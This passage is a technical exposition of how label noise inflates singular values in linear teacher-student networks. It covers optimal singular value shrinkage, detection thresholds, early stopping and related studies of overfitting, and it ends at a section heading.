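The squared bracket vanishes at ŝ = s̄O, which is the best value for the student. The other term does not depend on ŝ, so no choice of strength can remove it. For a rank-one teacher, with every noise mode at zero, the smallest possible test error is

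s̄²(1 − O²) / s̄² = 1 − O².

In the running example, the best strength is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, which gives the smallest error, 1 − 0.5625 ≈ 0.44. This strength is below both the data's 2.5 and the teacher's 2. A student that corrected the inflation exactly and used ŝ = 2 would have an error of 0.50.

Gavish and Donoho (2014), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values*, reached the same quadratic while studying how to remove noise from a low-rank matrix, with no network involved. They credit earlier work by Shabalin and Nobel for the approach. The method reduces one mode to a 2×2 matrix, which makes it easier to see the trade-off behind the student's weaker response than the teacher's. The two input directions are the teacher's v̄ and a perpendicular direction chosen so that the data's ṽ lies in their span. The two output directions are chosen in the same way.

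The running example has as many outputs as inputs, so the two cosines are equal. Each is √0.75 ≈ 0.866, which means that the data's vectors are 30 degrees away from the teacher's on both sides. The four entries of the 2×2 matrix are then:

| Input direction → output direction | Teacher | Student, ŝ = 2.5 | Student, ŝ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's → teacher's | 2 | 1.875 | 1.125 |
| Teacher's → perpendicular | 0 | 1.083 | 0.650 |
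| Perpendicular → teacher's | 0 | 1.083 | 0.650 |
| Perpendicular → perpendicular | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Squared distance from the teacher | 0 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

At ŝ = 2.5, the student nearly matches the teacher's one nonzero entry, but it also has three nonzero entries that should be zero. Lowering ŝ shrinks all four together. Going from 2.5 to 1.5 increases the squared error in the teacher's entry by 0.75 and reduces the squared error in the other three by a total of 1.75. Below 1.5, lowering ŝ further adds more error in the teacher's entry than it removes from the others.

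The quadratic is symmetric around s̄O, so a student at ŝ = 0.5 has the same test error as one at 2.5. The error returns to 1 at ŝ = 2s̄O, which is 3 in this example, so fully learning the strongest mode is still better than ignoring it, though far from optimal.

The training error gives no hint of where the best strength lies:

| Student | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every input | 1 | 1 |
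| Strongest mode at 2.5, all others at 0 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Strongest mode at 2, all others at 0 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Strongest mode at 1.5, all others at 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Equal to the data matrix | 0 | 25 |

Shrinking the strongest mode from 2.5 to 1.5 raises the training error by only 0.01, because the squared difference is 1 and the training data's total squared size is 104. The student that has the lowest test error leaves 95% of that total unexplained, and nearly all of the unexplained part is noise.

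Nadakuditi (2013), in *OptShrink*, distinguished approximating a noisy matrix from recovering the signal inside it. The closest approximation uses the data's own singular values, while recovering the signal requires smaller ones. Practitioners sometimes use the solution of the first problem for the second. He proved that, for large matrices, the data's singular value is always larger than the best weight for recovering the signal, and that the difference vanishes as the signal grows.

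His formula for the best weight also covers matrices of any size. For a data mode with vectors ũ and ṽ, it is

Σⱼ s̄ⱼ (ũ·ūⱼ)(ṽ·v̄ⱼ), summed over the teacher's modes,

or zero if this sum is negative. In the limit of large matrices only the matching teacher mode survives, and the sum becomes s̄O. Computing the weight from this formula requires knowing the teacher, which a student never does. The large-matrix theory gets around this by estimating the overlap from the data's singular values.

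### What the smallest error depends on

The limit 1 − O² applies to students that keep the data's singular vectors. A student whose vectors were closer to the teacher's could do better, but it would need information beyond the data matrix, such as that the teacher has many zero entries. Gavish and Donoho point out that the restriction follows from a symmetry requirement, that rotating the data matrix must rotate the estimate in the same way. The estimate then has to keep the data's singular vectors, and only its singular values can be chosen.

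For a teacher with several modes, the terms of the test error separate, and each has its own best value s̄ᵢOᵢ. The smallest possible error is the average of 1 − Oᵢ², weighted by the squared teacher singular values:

smallest test error = Σᵢ s̄ᵢ²(1 − Oᵢ²) / Σᵢ s̄ᵢ².

Suppose the running example had an additional teacher mode of strength 4, whose overlap is about 0.94. The best student values would be 3.75 for the mode at 4 and 1.5 for the mode at 2, leaving squared distances of 1.94 and 1.75. Their sum, 3.69, divided by the teacher's total squared size of 20, gives an error of 0.18. The stronger mode has a much smaller relative error but a slightly larger absolute error, because its small misalignment affects a larger output.

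Reaching this minimum requires setting each singular value separately. Gradient descent cannot do this, because a single training time determines how far all the modes have risen. Whether training can come close therefore depends on when each mode is learned.

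## How noisy labels inflate strong singular values and hide weak ones (2012 to 2018)

In large matrices, the teacher's singular values alone determine the data's singular values and how well the data's singular vectors match the teacher's. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché described the underlying effect, an abrupt change in the behaviour of the largest eigenvalue, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved a general version for rectangular matrices that also covers the singular vectors, and Lampinen and Ganguli applied it to the student's training data.

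### The noise bulk

Suppose first that there is no teacher, so the data matrix is pure Gaussian noise, with the usual variance of 1 divided by the number of inputs. Let A be the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, with A at most 1. As the matrix grows, its singular values fill a fixed band, the noise bulk, with density

p(s̃) = √(4A − (s̃² − 1 − A)²) / (πAs̃) for s̃ between 1 − √A and 1 + √A.

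Lampinen and Ganguli call this the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, although that name usually refers to the distribution of the squared singular values. Two large noise matrices drawn separately have different entries and singular vectors, but nearly the same singular values.

With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, A is 0.5 and the bulk runs from 0.29 to 1.71. In the running example, A is 1 and the density simplifies to √(4 − s̃²)/π, a quarter of an ellipse from 0 to 2. About 39 of the 100 noise modes are then above 1, but only about one is above 1.9. Having so few noise modes near the upper edge matters for detecting the teacher.

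### Adding a teacher mode

A teacher mode leaves a visible trace in the data only if its singular value s̄ is above the detection threshold A^(1/4). The matching data singular value is then outside the bulk, at

s̃ = √((1 + s̄²)(A + s̄²)) / s̄.

At or below the threshold, the largest data singular value stays at the edge of the bulk, 1 + √A, as if there were no teacher. The overlap is

O = √(1 − A(1 + s̄²)/(s̄²(A + s̄²))) × √(1 − (A + s̄²)/(s̄²(1 + s̄²)))

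above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The left factor is the cosine for the output directions and the right factor is the cosine for the input directions.

For a square matrix, the threshold is 1 and the formulas reduce to

s̃ = s̄ + 1/s̄ and O = 1 − 1/s̄².

The table lists a few values for the square case. The last two columns show the test-error formula applied to a rank-one teacher with every noise mode set to zero.

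| Teacher s̄ | Data s̃ | Overlap O | Best student strength s̄O | Smallest test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.12 |

The threshold is half the upper edge of the bulk. A teacher mode of strength 1.5 is weaker than the strongest noise modes, which are near 2, but its data singular value of 2.17 is above all of them. The formula s̄ + 1/s̄ gives 2.5 for teacher values of both 2 and 0.5, but it doesn't apply to 0.5, which is below the threshold. A data singular value of 2.5 in a large matrix therefore points to a teacher value of 2.

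Fewer outputs mean less noise, which lowers the threshold, but only as the fourth root of A, the ratio of outputs to inputs. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the threshold is 0.84. A teacher value of 2 then becomes 2.37 in the data, with an overlap of 0.82. The input direction is now less accurate than the output direction, with a squared cosine of 0.78 compared with 0.86, because it has twice as many coordinates that noise can perturb.

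Chen and colleagues repeat these formulas in an appendix with two misprints. They put the edge of the bulk at 1 + A in the formula for the data singular value, but correctly at 1 + √A in the density. The two agree for square matrices, but for A = 0.5 the misprint gives 1.5 instead of 1.71. Their overlap formula has s̄ in two places where it should have s̄², which would give an overlap of 0.5 instead of 0.75 in the running example.

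### Why noise inflates a singular value

In the running example, the data matrix maps the teacher's input direction v to 2u + Zv. The vector Zv has 100 random entries of variance 1/100, so its length is close to 1, and it is nearly perpendicular to u. The output therefore has length about √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24. The largest singular value is the most that the matrix stretches any input of length 1, so it must be at least about 2.24. Tilting the input slightly towards directions that the noise also happens to map along u increases the stretch further, up to 2.5.

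The exact value for a square matrix can be found by applying Z and Zᵀ in turn, starting from v. Z maps v to a random output vector of length about 1. Zᵀ maps that vector to v plus a new random input vector, also of length about 1, and so on. In a large matrix each new vector is nearly perpendicular to all earlier ones, so v starts a long chain of vectors, each linked to the next with strength 1. The teacher's output direction u starts a separate chain of the same kind, and the teacher's mode links u to v with strength s̄.

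The strongest singular vectors of the data matrix put some weight on every direction in the two chains. By the definition of singular vectors, s̃ times the weight on a direction equals the sum of its neighbours' weights, each multiplied by the strength of the link. Suppose both heads have weight 1 and the weight changes by a constant factor r at each step away from them. A direction inside a chain then satisfies

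s̃ = 1/r + r.

A head has two neighbours, the other head and the next direction in its own chain, so

s̃ = s̄ + r.

Both equations hold only if r = 1/s̄, which gives s̃ = s̄ + 1/s̄. The first noise direction in the chain contributes the inflation of 1/s̄.

The same weights give the overlap. In the running example they are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The squared weights on the input side sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and v contributes 1 of that. The squared cosine between v and the data's input vector is therefore 3/4. The squared cosine on the output side is also 3/4, so the overlap is 0.75.

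### Why the threshold is sharp

The chain argument requires the weights to shrink away from the teacher's directions, so r = 1/s̄ must be below 1, which means s̄ must be above 1. For a weaker teacher mode, the weights would grow along the chain, which is impossible for a singular vector. The data's strongest singular vectors then spread over so many noise directions that the teacher's share vanishes as the matrix grows.

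Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derived the threshold from an equation that covers many kinds of noise. In the square case, a data singular value z outside the bulk has to satisfy

average of z/(z² − t²) over all noise singular values t = 1/s̄.

The left side decreases as z moves away from the bulk, so it is largest at the edge, where it equals 1 for Gaussian noise. If s̄ is below 1, the right side is above 1 and the equation has no solution, so no singular value leaves the bulk. At z = 2.5 the left side is 0.5, which corresponds to a teacher singular value of 2.

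The left side stays finite at the edge because the density of the noise singular values falls to zero there. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give a contrasting example, a random orthogonal noise matrix whose singular values all equal 1. As z approaches 1, the left side grows without limit, so the equation has a solution for every teacher mode, however weak. The largest data singular value is then (s̄ + √(s̄² + 4))/2. A teacher mode of 0.8, which Gaussian noise would hide, would appear at 1.48, well above the noise singular values at 1.

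### What the student has to undo

To generalise well, a student has to shrink the singular values that noise has inflated. For square matrices, noise raises a teacher singular value s̄ to s̄ + 1/s̄, while the best student value is s̄O = s̄ − 1/s̄. The student therefore has to shrink the noisy value by 2/s̄, twice the amount that noise added.

Weak modes need the largest reduction. The best strength is 12% below the data value for a teacher mode of 4, 40% below it for a mode of 2, and 82% below it for a mode of 1.2. Scaling all singular values by the same factor, or subtracting the same amount from each, would shrink the strong modes too much or the weak ones too little.

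Below the threshold the overlap is zero, so giving any strength to the data's top mode only adds error. Gavish and Donoho describe such teacher modes as engulfed in the noise bulk, which makes the data's corresponding singular vectors useless. Adjusting the data's singular values cannot recover these modes, and the best choice is to set those values to zero. For a rank-one teacher of strength 0.8, a student that outputs zero for every input is as good as any student that keeps the data's singular vectors.

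The data still contain the weak mode, however. Along the teacher's own directions, uᵀW̃v = 0.8 + uᵀZv, where the random part has a typical size of 0.1 in the running example. Anyone who knew u and v could estimate the mode's strength fairly well, but the data matrix's singular vectors don't provide those directions.

Other methods might find the directions if the signal had structure they could use. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018) summarizes earlier proofs that, in some related models, no statistical test can reliably detect a signal below the threshold at which the top eigenvalue reveals it. *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model* (2018) mentions non-rigorous calculations suggesting that, for certain distributions of the signal's entries, estimation is possible below this threshold but takes a lot of computation. Lampinen and Ganguli choose the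 teacher's singular vectors at random, so their students have no such structure to use.

A related task can also supply the missing information. Lampinen and Ganguli trained one student on two tasks that share 100 inputs and have 50 outputs each. Suppose one task has a single mode of strength 0.8, just below the threshold of 0.84 for a matrix of this shape. If the other task has a mode of strength 3 with the same input direction, the combined teacher has one mode of strength √(0.8² + 3²) ≈ 3.1. This is well above the threshold of 1 for the combined data matrix, which is square, so the mode is easy to detect. The strong task's data reveal the input direction that both modes share. If the input directions differ, joint training can make a task with a clear signal worse, because noise and structure from the other task tilt its singular vectors.

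### Assumptions and small matrices

The formulas are limits for matrices whose dimensions grow in a fixed ratio while the teacher's rank and singular values stay the same. They assume the noise has no preferred direction relative to the teacher. Independent Gaussian noise meets this condition for any teacher, because rotating it does not change its distribution. Gavish and Donoho note that the formulas also hold for other independent noise with a finite fourth moment if the teacher's singular vectors are random.

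Correlated noise entries change the numbers, but the general behaviour can remain. According to *ScreeNOT* (2020), there is still a threshold, the singular values above it are displaced, and the singular vectors are imperfectly aligned. The threshold then depends on the distribution of the noise's singular values. Correlated inputs can produce such noise in the training data.

In a finite matrix, the sharp threshold becomes a gradual transition. Ding (2017), in *High dimensional deformed rectangular matrices with applications in matrix denoising*, derived how quickly the limits take hold as the number of inputs N grows. The rates leave out constant factors, so the numbers for the running example are only orders of magnitude:

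| Quantity | Rate | At N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation of the largest squared noise singular value | N^(−2/3) | 0.05 |
| Width of the transition around the threshold | N^(−1/3) | 0.2 |
| Error in the squared cosines well above the threshold | N^(−1/2) | 0.1 |
| Squared cosines well below the threshold | 1/N | 0.01 |

The transition becomes ten times narrower only when the matrix has a thousand times as many inputs. At size 100 it covers teacher values from roughly 0.8 to 1.2. The two weakest modes in the table of teacher values are at the ends of this range, so their overlaps can differ noticeably from the predicted 0 and 0.31. Near the threshold, Ding's upper bound on the squared cosine is of order N^(−1/3) instead of 1/N, or about 0.2 at size 100. The running example's teacher value of 2 is far from this range, but its data singular value still varies from one noise matrix to the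 next. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi showed that this variation is proportional to 1/√N.

Teacher modes with similar strengths also interfere with one another. Ding estimates that the squared cosine between one mode's data vector and another mode's teacher vector is of order 1/(N(s̄ᵢ − s̄ⱼ)²). For N = 100, this is about 0.04 when the strengths are 2 and 1.5, but it reaches 1 when they are 2 and 1.9, so the estimate no longer guarantees that the data's singular vectors separate the two modes. When the strengths are exactly equal, even the limit theorem predicts only how well a data vector aligns with the space the modes span together, not how well it aligns with each mode.

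Simulations suggest that the formulas are useful for matrices well short of the large-size limit. Lampinen and Ganguli compared the predicted bulk, inflation and overlap with simulated 100×100 matrices and found good agreement. Gavish and Donoho tested the predicted squared error of estimates built from these formulas on matrices of size 20 to 100, with Gaussian, uniform and heavy-tailed Student noise. The predictions were useful even for the smaller matrices, and the low-rank assumption held up when the rank was at most about a tenth of the matrix size.

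## Early stopping, overfitting and the best possible shrinkage (2014 to 2026)

Lampinen and Ganguli combined the learning curve, which gives the strength of every student mode at any time, with the noise formulas, which give the data's singular values and the overlap between its singular vectors and the teacher's. For a student with an aligned start, this gives the training and test errors in terms of the teacher's singular values, the shape of the network, the starting strength and the training time.

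### Both errors as functions of time

Write ŝ(s̃, t) for the strength that a student mode has reached at time t on its way to the data singular value s̃. A student with m outputs, d hidden units and a teacher of rank k has room for the k teacher modes and the d − k strongest noise modes. Its errors are

test error(t) = [ (d − k)⟨ŝ(s̃, t)²⟩ + Σᵢ (ŝᵢ(t)² − 2ŝᵢ(t)s̄ᵢOᵢ + s̄ᵢ²) ] / Σᵢ s̄ᵢ²

training error(t) = [ (m − d)⟨s̃²⟩ₒᵤₜ + (d − k)⟨(s̃ − ŝ(s̃, t))²⟩ + Σᵢ (s̃ᵢ − ŝᵢ(t))² ] / Σⱼ s̃ⱼ²

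The sums over i cover the teacher modes, and the sum over j covers all data modes. Plain angle brackets denote an average over the noise modes that the student is wide enough to learn. The bracket marked "out" denotes an average over the weaker noise modes that it is too narrow to learn, and its term disappears when the student has full width.

Training sweeps through the data's singular values from large to small. It reaches the teacher's modes first if they lie above the noise bulk, and both errors drop. It then enters the bulk, where the training error keeps falling because noise modes are part of the training data, while the test error rises with every noise mode learned. In the running example, with a starting strength of 0.001, the formulas give:

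| Time | Top mode | Noise mode at the bulk edge | Noise term in test error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.40 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 1.49 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 1.65 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 1.75 | 1.79 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| ∞ | 2.50 | 2.00 | 24.75 | 25.4 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, the test error is lowest after about 149 steps. After about 176 steps, the student is no better than one that always outputs zero. At the best stopping time, the training error is still about 0.86, so the student has fitted only a small part of its training data.

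### Simulated students

In Lampinen and Ganguli's simulations, the test error of students trained on a rank-one teacher dropped sharply once if the teacher's mode was strong enough. With a rank-three teacher, it dropped once for each mode. The test error then rose as the students learned the noise.

Students with random starts lagged behind the formulas' predictions, mostly late in training. They still reached almost exactly the same lowest test error as the aligned students. Their best stopping time was slightly later, mainly when the teacher's mode was weak.

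Lampinen and Ganguli attributed the longer lag of students with three hidden layers to the alignment of the singular vectors. Stronger modes aligned faster, and a mode of strength 2 aligned at about the same pace whether it was the teacher's only mode or the weakest of three. In the deeper students, alignment finished only around the time the singular value rose. The lowest test errors still matched.

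Lampinen and Ganguli repeated the experiment with leaky ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and scale negative ones down. The errors again fell in stages and levelled off when the signal was strong, and then the students overfit. The nonlinear students started to overfit earlier than the linear ones, especially with three hidden layers. As a likely explanation, which they did not test separately, they suggest that noise modes can "stow away" on strong signal modes. In a linear network with an aligned start, perpendicular modes do not affect each other, so a weak noise mode has to grow by itself. A nonlinearity mixes the modes, and a noise mode may grow faster by using hidden units that a signal mode has already strengthened.

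### Why student width matters little

The width d enters the test error only through the noise term. If training stops while that term is small, the error depends on the teacher's singular values and their overlaps, which depend on the task. Lampinen and Ganguli conclude that any bound on generalisation error based only on a network's architecture is likely to be very loose.

If the student in the running example has 10 hidden units instead of 100, it learns only the nine strongest of the noise modes, and its test error after unlimited training is about 8 instead of 25. Its lowest test error improves only from 0.61 to 0.58, because those nine modes already cause about three quarters of the wide student's noise term when its error is lowest. In simulations with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a rank-one teacher, Lampinen and Ganguli found almost the same lowest error for students of different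 widths. Narrower students with random initial weights took longer to reach it, because fewer hidden units meant a smaller initial overlap with the teacher's mode.

### Why random labels take longer to learn

Deep networks can fit random labels, but often more slowly than real ones. The same sweep explains this in linear students. Lampinen and Ganguli replaced the recorded outputs with independent Gaussian numbers of the same variance. The training data then had the same total squared size, but the part that came from the teacher was spread over all modes instead of concentrated in a few.

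The noise bulk of the random data matrix is stretched by the factor √(1 + Σs̄²/m). (The paper prints the noise part of this variance with an extra factor of 1/n, which would wrongly put the bulk's edge at 0.45 in the running example.) In the running example the factor is 1.02, so the largest singular value is 2.04, compared with 2.5 for the teacher's data. Starting from 0.001, this mode reaches half its strength at t ≈ 1.87, while the teacher's mode does so at t ≈ 1.56. With a teacher mode of 4 the gap is much wider, and the times are 1.78 and 0.98. A student of full width still reaches zero training error on random labels.

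### Does the best stopping time come before the noise?

For a rank-one teacher above the detection threshold, Lampinen and Ganguli argue that it is best to stop training before the sweep reaches the noise bulk, so they drop the noise term. The best strength for the top mode is then s̄O, which gives the lowest error, 1 − O². The learning curve shows when the top mode reaches s̄O. Lampinen and Ganguli report that this error matched simulated gradient descent for rank-one teachers.

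The running example fits this argument poorly. The top mode should stop at 1.5, but by the time it gets there, a noise mode at the edge of the bulk has reached 0.53. The other noise modes are weaker, but all 99 together raise the test error from 0.44 to 0.73. The error is lowest, at 0.61, when training stops earlier, with the top mode only at 1.02.

A smaller start or an additional layer separates the modes better:

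| Weight matrices | Starting strength | Edge noise mode when top mode is at 1.5 | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

A one-layer student learns every mode at the same rate, so training has to stop almost immediately and early stopping gains almost nothing. A two-layer student with a very small initialization comes close to the predicted 0.44, but takes about twice as many steps as with an initialization of 0.001. A three-layer student reaches 0.44 from an initialization of 0.001.

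The approximation's accuracy also depends on the strength of the teacher. A teacher singular value of 4 appears in the data as 4.25, far above the edge of the noise bulk at 2. When the top mode reaches its best strength, the noise adds only 0.005 to a test error of 0.12, so the approximation is accurate in this case.

The approximation gets worse as the matrix grows, because the noise term is a sum over noise modes, whose number grows with the matrix, while the teacher's contribution stays fixed. In a version of the running example with 1,000 inputs and outputs, the noise would add about 2.9 to the test error by the time the top mode reached 1.5. Reducing the starting strength from 0.001 to 0.000001 cuts the noise term at that point by a factor of about 30, so keeping the noise term the same with ten times as many noise modes requires a starting strength roughly a hundred times smaller. Stopping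 therefore precedes the noise if the starting strength is small enough, and how small it must be depends on the matrix size, the depth and the strength of the teacher.

### Shrinking the data matrix directly

With white inputs, the data matrix is available without any training. One can compute its singular values and vectors, keep the vectors, and set each student singular value to its best strength. The best strength s̄O contains the teacher's singular value, but a formula that Gavish and Donoho published in 2014 expresses it through the data's singular value alone:

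ŝ = √((s̃² − A − 1)² − 4A) / s̃ if s̃ is above 1 + √A, and ŝ = 0 otherwise.

For a square matrix this becomes

ŝ = √(s̃² − 4).

In the square case, the data value is s̃ = s̄ + 1/s̄ and the best strength is s̄ − 1/s̄. Their squares differ by 4, so the best strength equals √(s̃² − 4). In the running example the rule gives √(6.25 − 4) = 1.5, and it sets everything inside the bulk to zero.

Lampinen and Ganguli's algorithm takes more steps to reach the same values. It finds the data singular values that stand out from the bulk, inverts the inflation formula to estimate the teacher's values, computes the overlaps and sets each student value to s̄O. They present it as an alternative to gradient descent that provably does at least as well.

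Gavish and Donoho prove that, in the limit of large matrices, no continuous rule applied to each singular value separately has a lower squared error than this one, whatever the teacher's rank and singular values. Choosing all the singular values jointly does not lower the error either, as long as rotating the data rotates the estimate in the same way.

In large matrices, students trained by gradient descent from random Gaussian weights cannot beat the rule on average. These starting weights have no preferred directions, so the average of the student's map over all random starts rotates with the data, and such a map cannot beat the rule. Squared error is convex, so this averaged map does at least as well as the individual students do on average.

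The best shrinkage rule depends on how one measures error. Gavish and Donoho found that undoing the inflation, which gives 2 in the running example, minimizes the largest singular value of the error matrix. The best strength is 1 for the sum of the error's singular values and 1.5 for the sum of their squares, on which the test error is based.

### Keeping or dropping modes

A simpler method keeps the strong modes without shrinking them and drops the rest. Gavish and Donoho (2013) derived the best cutoff in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*. Dropping a mode gives a squared error of s̄². Keeping it gives s̃² − 2s̃s̄O + s̄², which is smaller only if s̃ is below 2s̄O. In the square case this means s̃ < 2√(s̃² − 4), or s̃ > 4/√3 ≈ 2.309.

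This cut, at about 2.309, is above the bulk's edge at 2. A data mode between these values comes from the teacher, but its singular vectors are so inaccurate that including it at full strength gives a larger error than leaving it out. This affects teacher modes between 1 and about 1.73. Many practitioners plot the singular values and cut at the visible gap, which is close to the bulk's edge. Gavish and Donoho show that, in large matrices, this is never better than their threshold and sometimes worse.

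The squared error that one teacher mode contributes under different rules, for square matrices, is:

| Rule | Teacher 1.5 | Teacher 2 | Teacher 4 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shrinkage, √(s̃² − 4) | 1.56 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2 |
| Keep above 2.309, drop below | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2.19 | 3 |
| Always keep the teacher's modes | 3.33 | 2.75 | 2.19 | 5 |
| Subtract 2 from every singular value | 2.00 | 2.75 | 4.19 | 6 |

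Always keeping the teacher's modes does worse than the threshold, even though it requires knowing the teacher's rank and the threshold does not. Subtracting a constant works well for weak modes but shrinks strong ones far too much. At a teacher value of 2 the three simpler rules tie, because they leave the student at either 2.5 or 0.5, which are equally far from the best value of 1.5. Early stopping in a two-layer student compares well with them here, with a squared error of 2.43 from a start of 0.001 and 1.79 from 0.000001.

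All these formulas use the noise level as the unit. If the noise level is unknown, it can be estimated from the data, because almost all singular values of a large data matrix with a low-rank teacher come from noise. For square matrices, Gavish and Donoho set the threshold at 2.858 times the median singular value. Early stopping instead needs held-out examples to determine when to stop.

Direct shrinkage also works after training. A full-width student that has trained for very long equals the data matrix, so applying the rule to its singular values gives the same result as applying it to the data. Overfitting has raised the test error to 25 by then, but it hasn't destroyed any information about the teacher. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, found a related result for one-layer students that start from random weights. With white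 inputs, the teacher's mode stays separate from the noise bulk once training has separated them.

### One stopping time for two modes

Early stopping can come very close to the best error for a rank-one teacher, because only one mode has to stop at the right time. If the teacher instead has two modes, of strength 4 and 1.5, in a square problem of size 100, they appear in the data at 4.25 and 2.17. Their best student strengths are 3.75 and 0.83, and the noise modes reach up to 2.

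| Two-layer student | Teacher mode 4 | Teacher mode 1.5 | Edge noise mode | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start 0.001, best time (t = 1.24) | 3.82 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.219 |
| Start 0.001, weak mode at its best (t = 1.66) | 4.24 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.274 |
| Start 0.000001, best time (t = 3.17) | 4.25 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.213 |
| Direct shrinkage | 3.75 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.191 |

With a starting value of 0.001, the best time to stop is when the strong mode is about the right size, although the student has barely begun to learn the weak mode by then. Waiting for the weak mode lets in too much noise, because its singular value in the data, 2.17, is close to the noise bulk. With a much smaller starting value, it is better to let the strong mode overshoot to 4.25 while the weak mode grows.

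An even smaller initialization cannot close the gap. As the initialization shrinks toward zero, training removes all the noise, but the strong mode finishes before the weak one begins. Training can then stop with the strong mode at 3.75 and the weak one missing, which gives an error of 0.229, or with the strong mode at 4.25 and the weak one at 0.83, which gives 0.205. Both errors are above 0.191. Using one stopping time adds only modestly to the error here, and most of the remaining error comes from the misaligned singular vectors, which neither method can correct.

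### Late overfitting in nonlinear networks

Nonlinear networks have no single data matrix to shrink, so they have no equally simple alternative to early stopping. Several recent studies have examined whether these networks also learn the signal first and the noise later.

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) come closest to the setting of this theory in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*. Their teacher is linear with a single output, and their student has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Because the student starts from small weights, every hidden unit turns towards the teacher's direction or its opposite before the network fits the data. In a follow-up experiment, they added Gaussian noise to the labels once, before training, and trained students with 20 inputs and 16 hidden units on 2,000 examples,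 one example per step.

Without noise, these students fit the teacher after about 8,000 steps. With noise a tenth as large as the signal, the hidden units at step 10,000 were within 0.03 radians of the teacher's direction, compared with 0.015 without noise. The network's error on clean data was within a small factor of that of least squares, the best linear fit to the training data. By step 200,000 the largest angle had grown to 0.43 radians and the training loss had fallen below the least-squares value. No linear student can reach a loss that low, so the network must have used its nonlinearity to fit the noise. Overfitting began earlier with only 200 examples, fewer than the network's 336 weights. With noise as large as the signal, the largest angle was already 0.38 radians at step 10,000.

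Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, also found that learning comes before overfitting for nonlinear targets that depend on one hidden direction of the input. Their analysis uses methods from statistical physics and a Gaussian approximation of the network. When the output weights start small, the network learns the direction in a time that does not depend on its width. Overfitting takes a time proportional to the width. Given enough time, the network fits the noisy data exactly and loses the direction it had learned. In the aligned linear student, the time at which a noise mode rises depends only on its singular value, the starting strength and the depth, not on the width.

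Fitting the noise does not always hurt. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image classifiers on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and on 1,400 cars randomly labelled as cats or dogs. In small or shallow networks, the error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as the network memorised the cars. Larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest error after they had memorised every car, and further training hardly increased it.

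They explain this with a kernel method, which makes predictions using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In high dimensions, the kernel acts as the sum of two parts. One is linear and learns the rule shared by all examples. The other compares each training example only with itself, so it can store a random label with almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. After unlimited training, the method fits every label but shrinks the rule it learns, multiplying it in each input direction by s/(s + b), where s is the strength of that direction in the data and b is the relative weight of the memorising part. If b is below a critical value, stopping early helps. Otherwise, the test error falls until the end of training. When b equals the critical value, the fully trained method does better than any other kernel in this family at any stopping time.

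The linear student with white inputs has no such storage, so every noise mode it learns adds to its test error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how training a deep network would produce the favourable kind of storage that their kernel has by design.

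## How gradient noise shrinks singular values and collapses the weak ones (2023)

Early stopping keeps noise modes out of the student only if training ends in time. Chen and colleagues showed that fresh label noise pulls singular values towards zero, which keeps weak modes small however long training lasts and eliminates every mode below a threshold.

### Noise proportional to size

Suppose a coin toss decides at each step whether a quantity grows by half or shrinks by half. One gain and one loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so after ten of each only about 6% remains. The typical run therefore shrinks, but the average factor per step is 1, and the average over many runs stays constant because a few runs grow very large.

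Brownian motion, written B, is a random path that starts at zero and is the continuous version of adding up coin tosses. Its change over any interval of length t is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance t, and does not depend on the path before that interval. Over a short time dt, the change dB is typically about √dt in size, which is much larger than dt.

Geometric Brownian motion is a quantity θ with a steady growth rate μ and random shocks proportional to its own size:

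dθ = μθ dt + cθ dB.

To see where a typical path goes, take the logarithm. Ordinary calculus would give d ln θ = dθ/θ, but ln(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, and here x² contains c²dB². That square averages c²dt, which is as large as the growth term, so it has to stay:

d ln θ = (μ − c²/2) dt + c dB.

The extra −c²/2 is Itô's correction. If μ is below c²/2, θ goes to zero even when its average grows. With μ = 0.3 and c = 1, the average at time 50 is about three million times the starting value, while the median is 0.005% of the starting value.

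### Weights that training cannot leave

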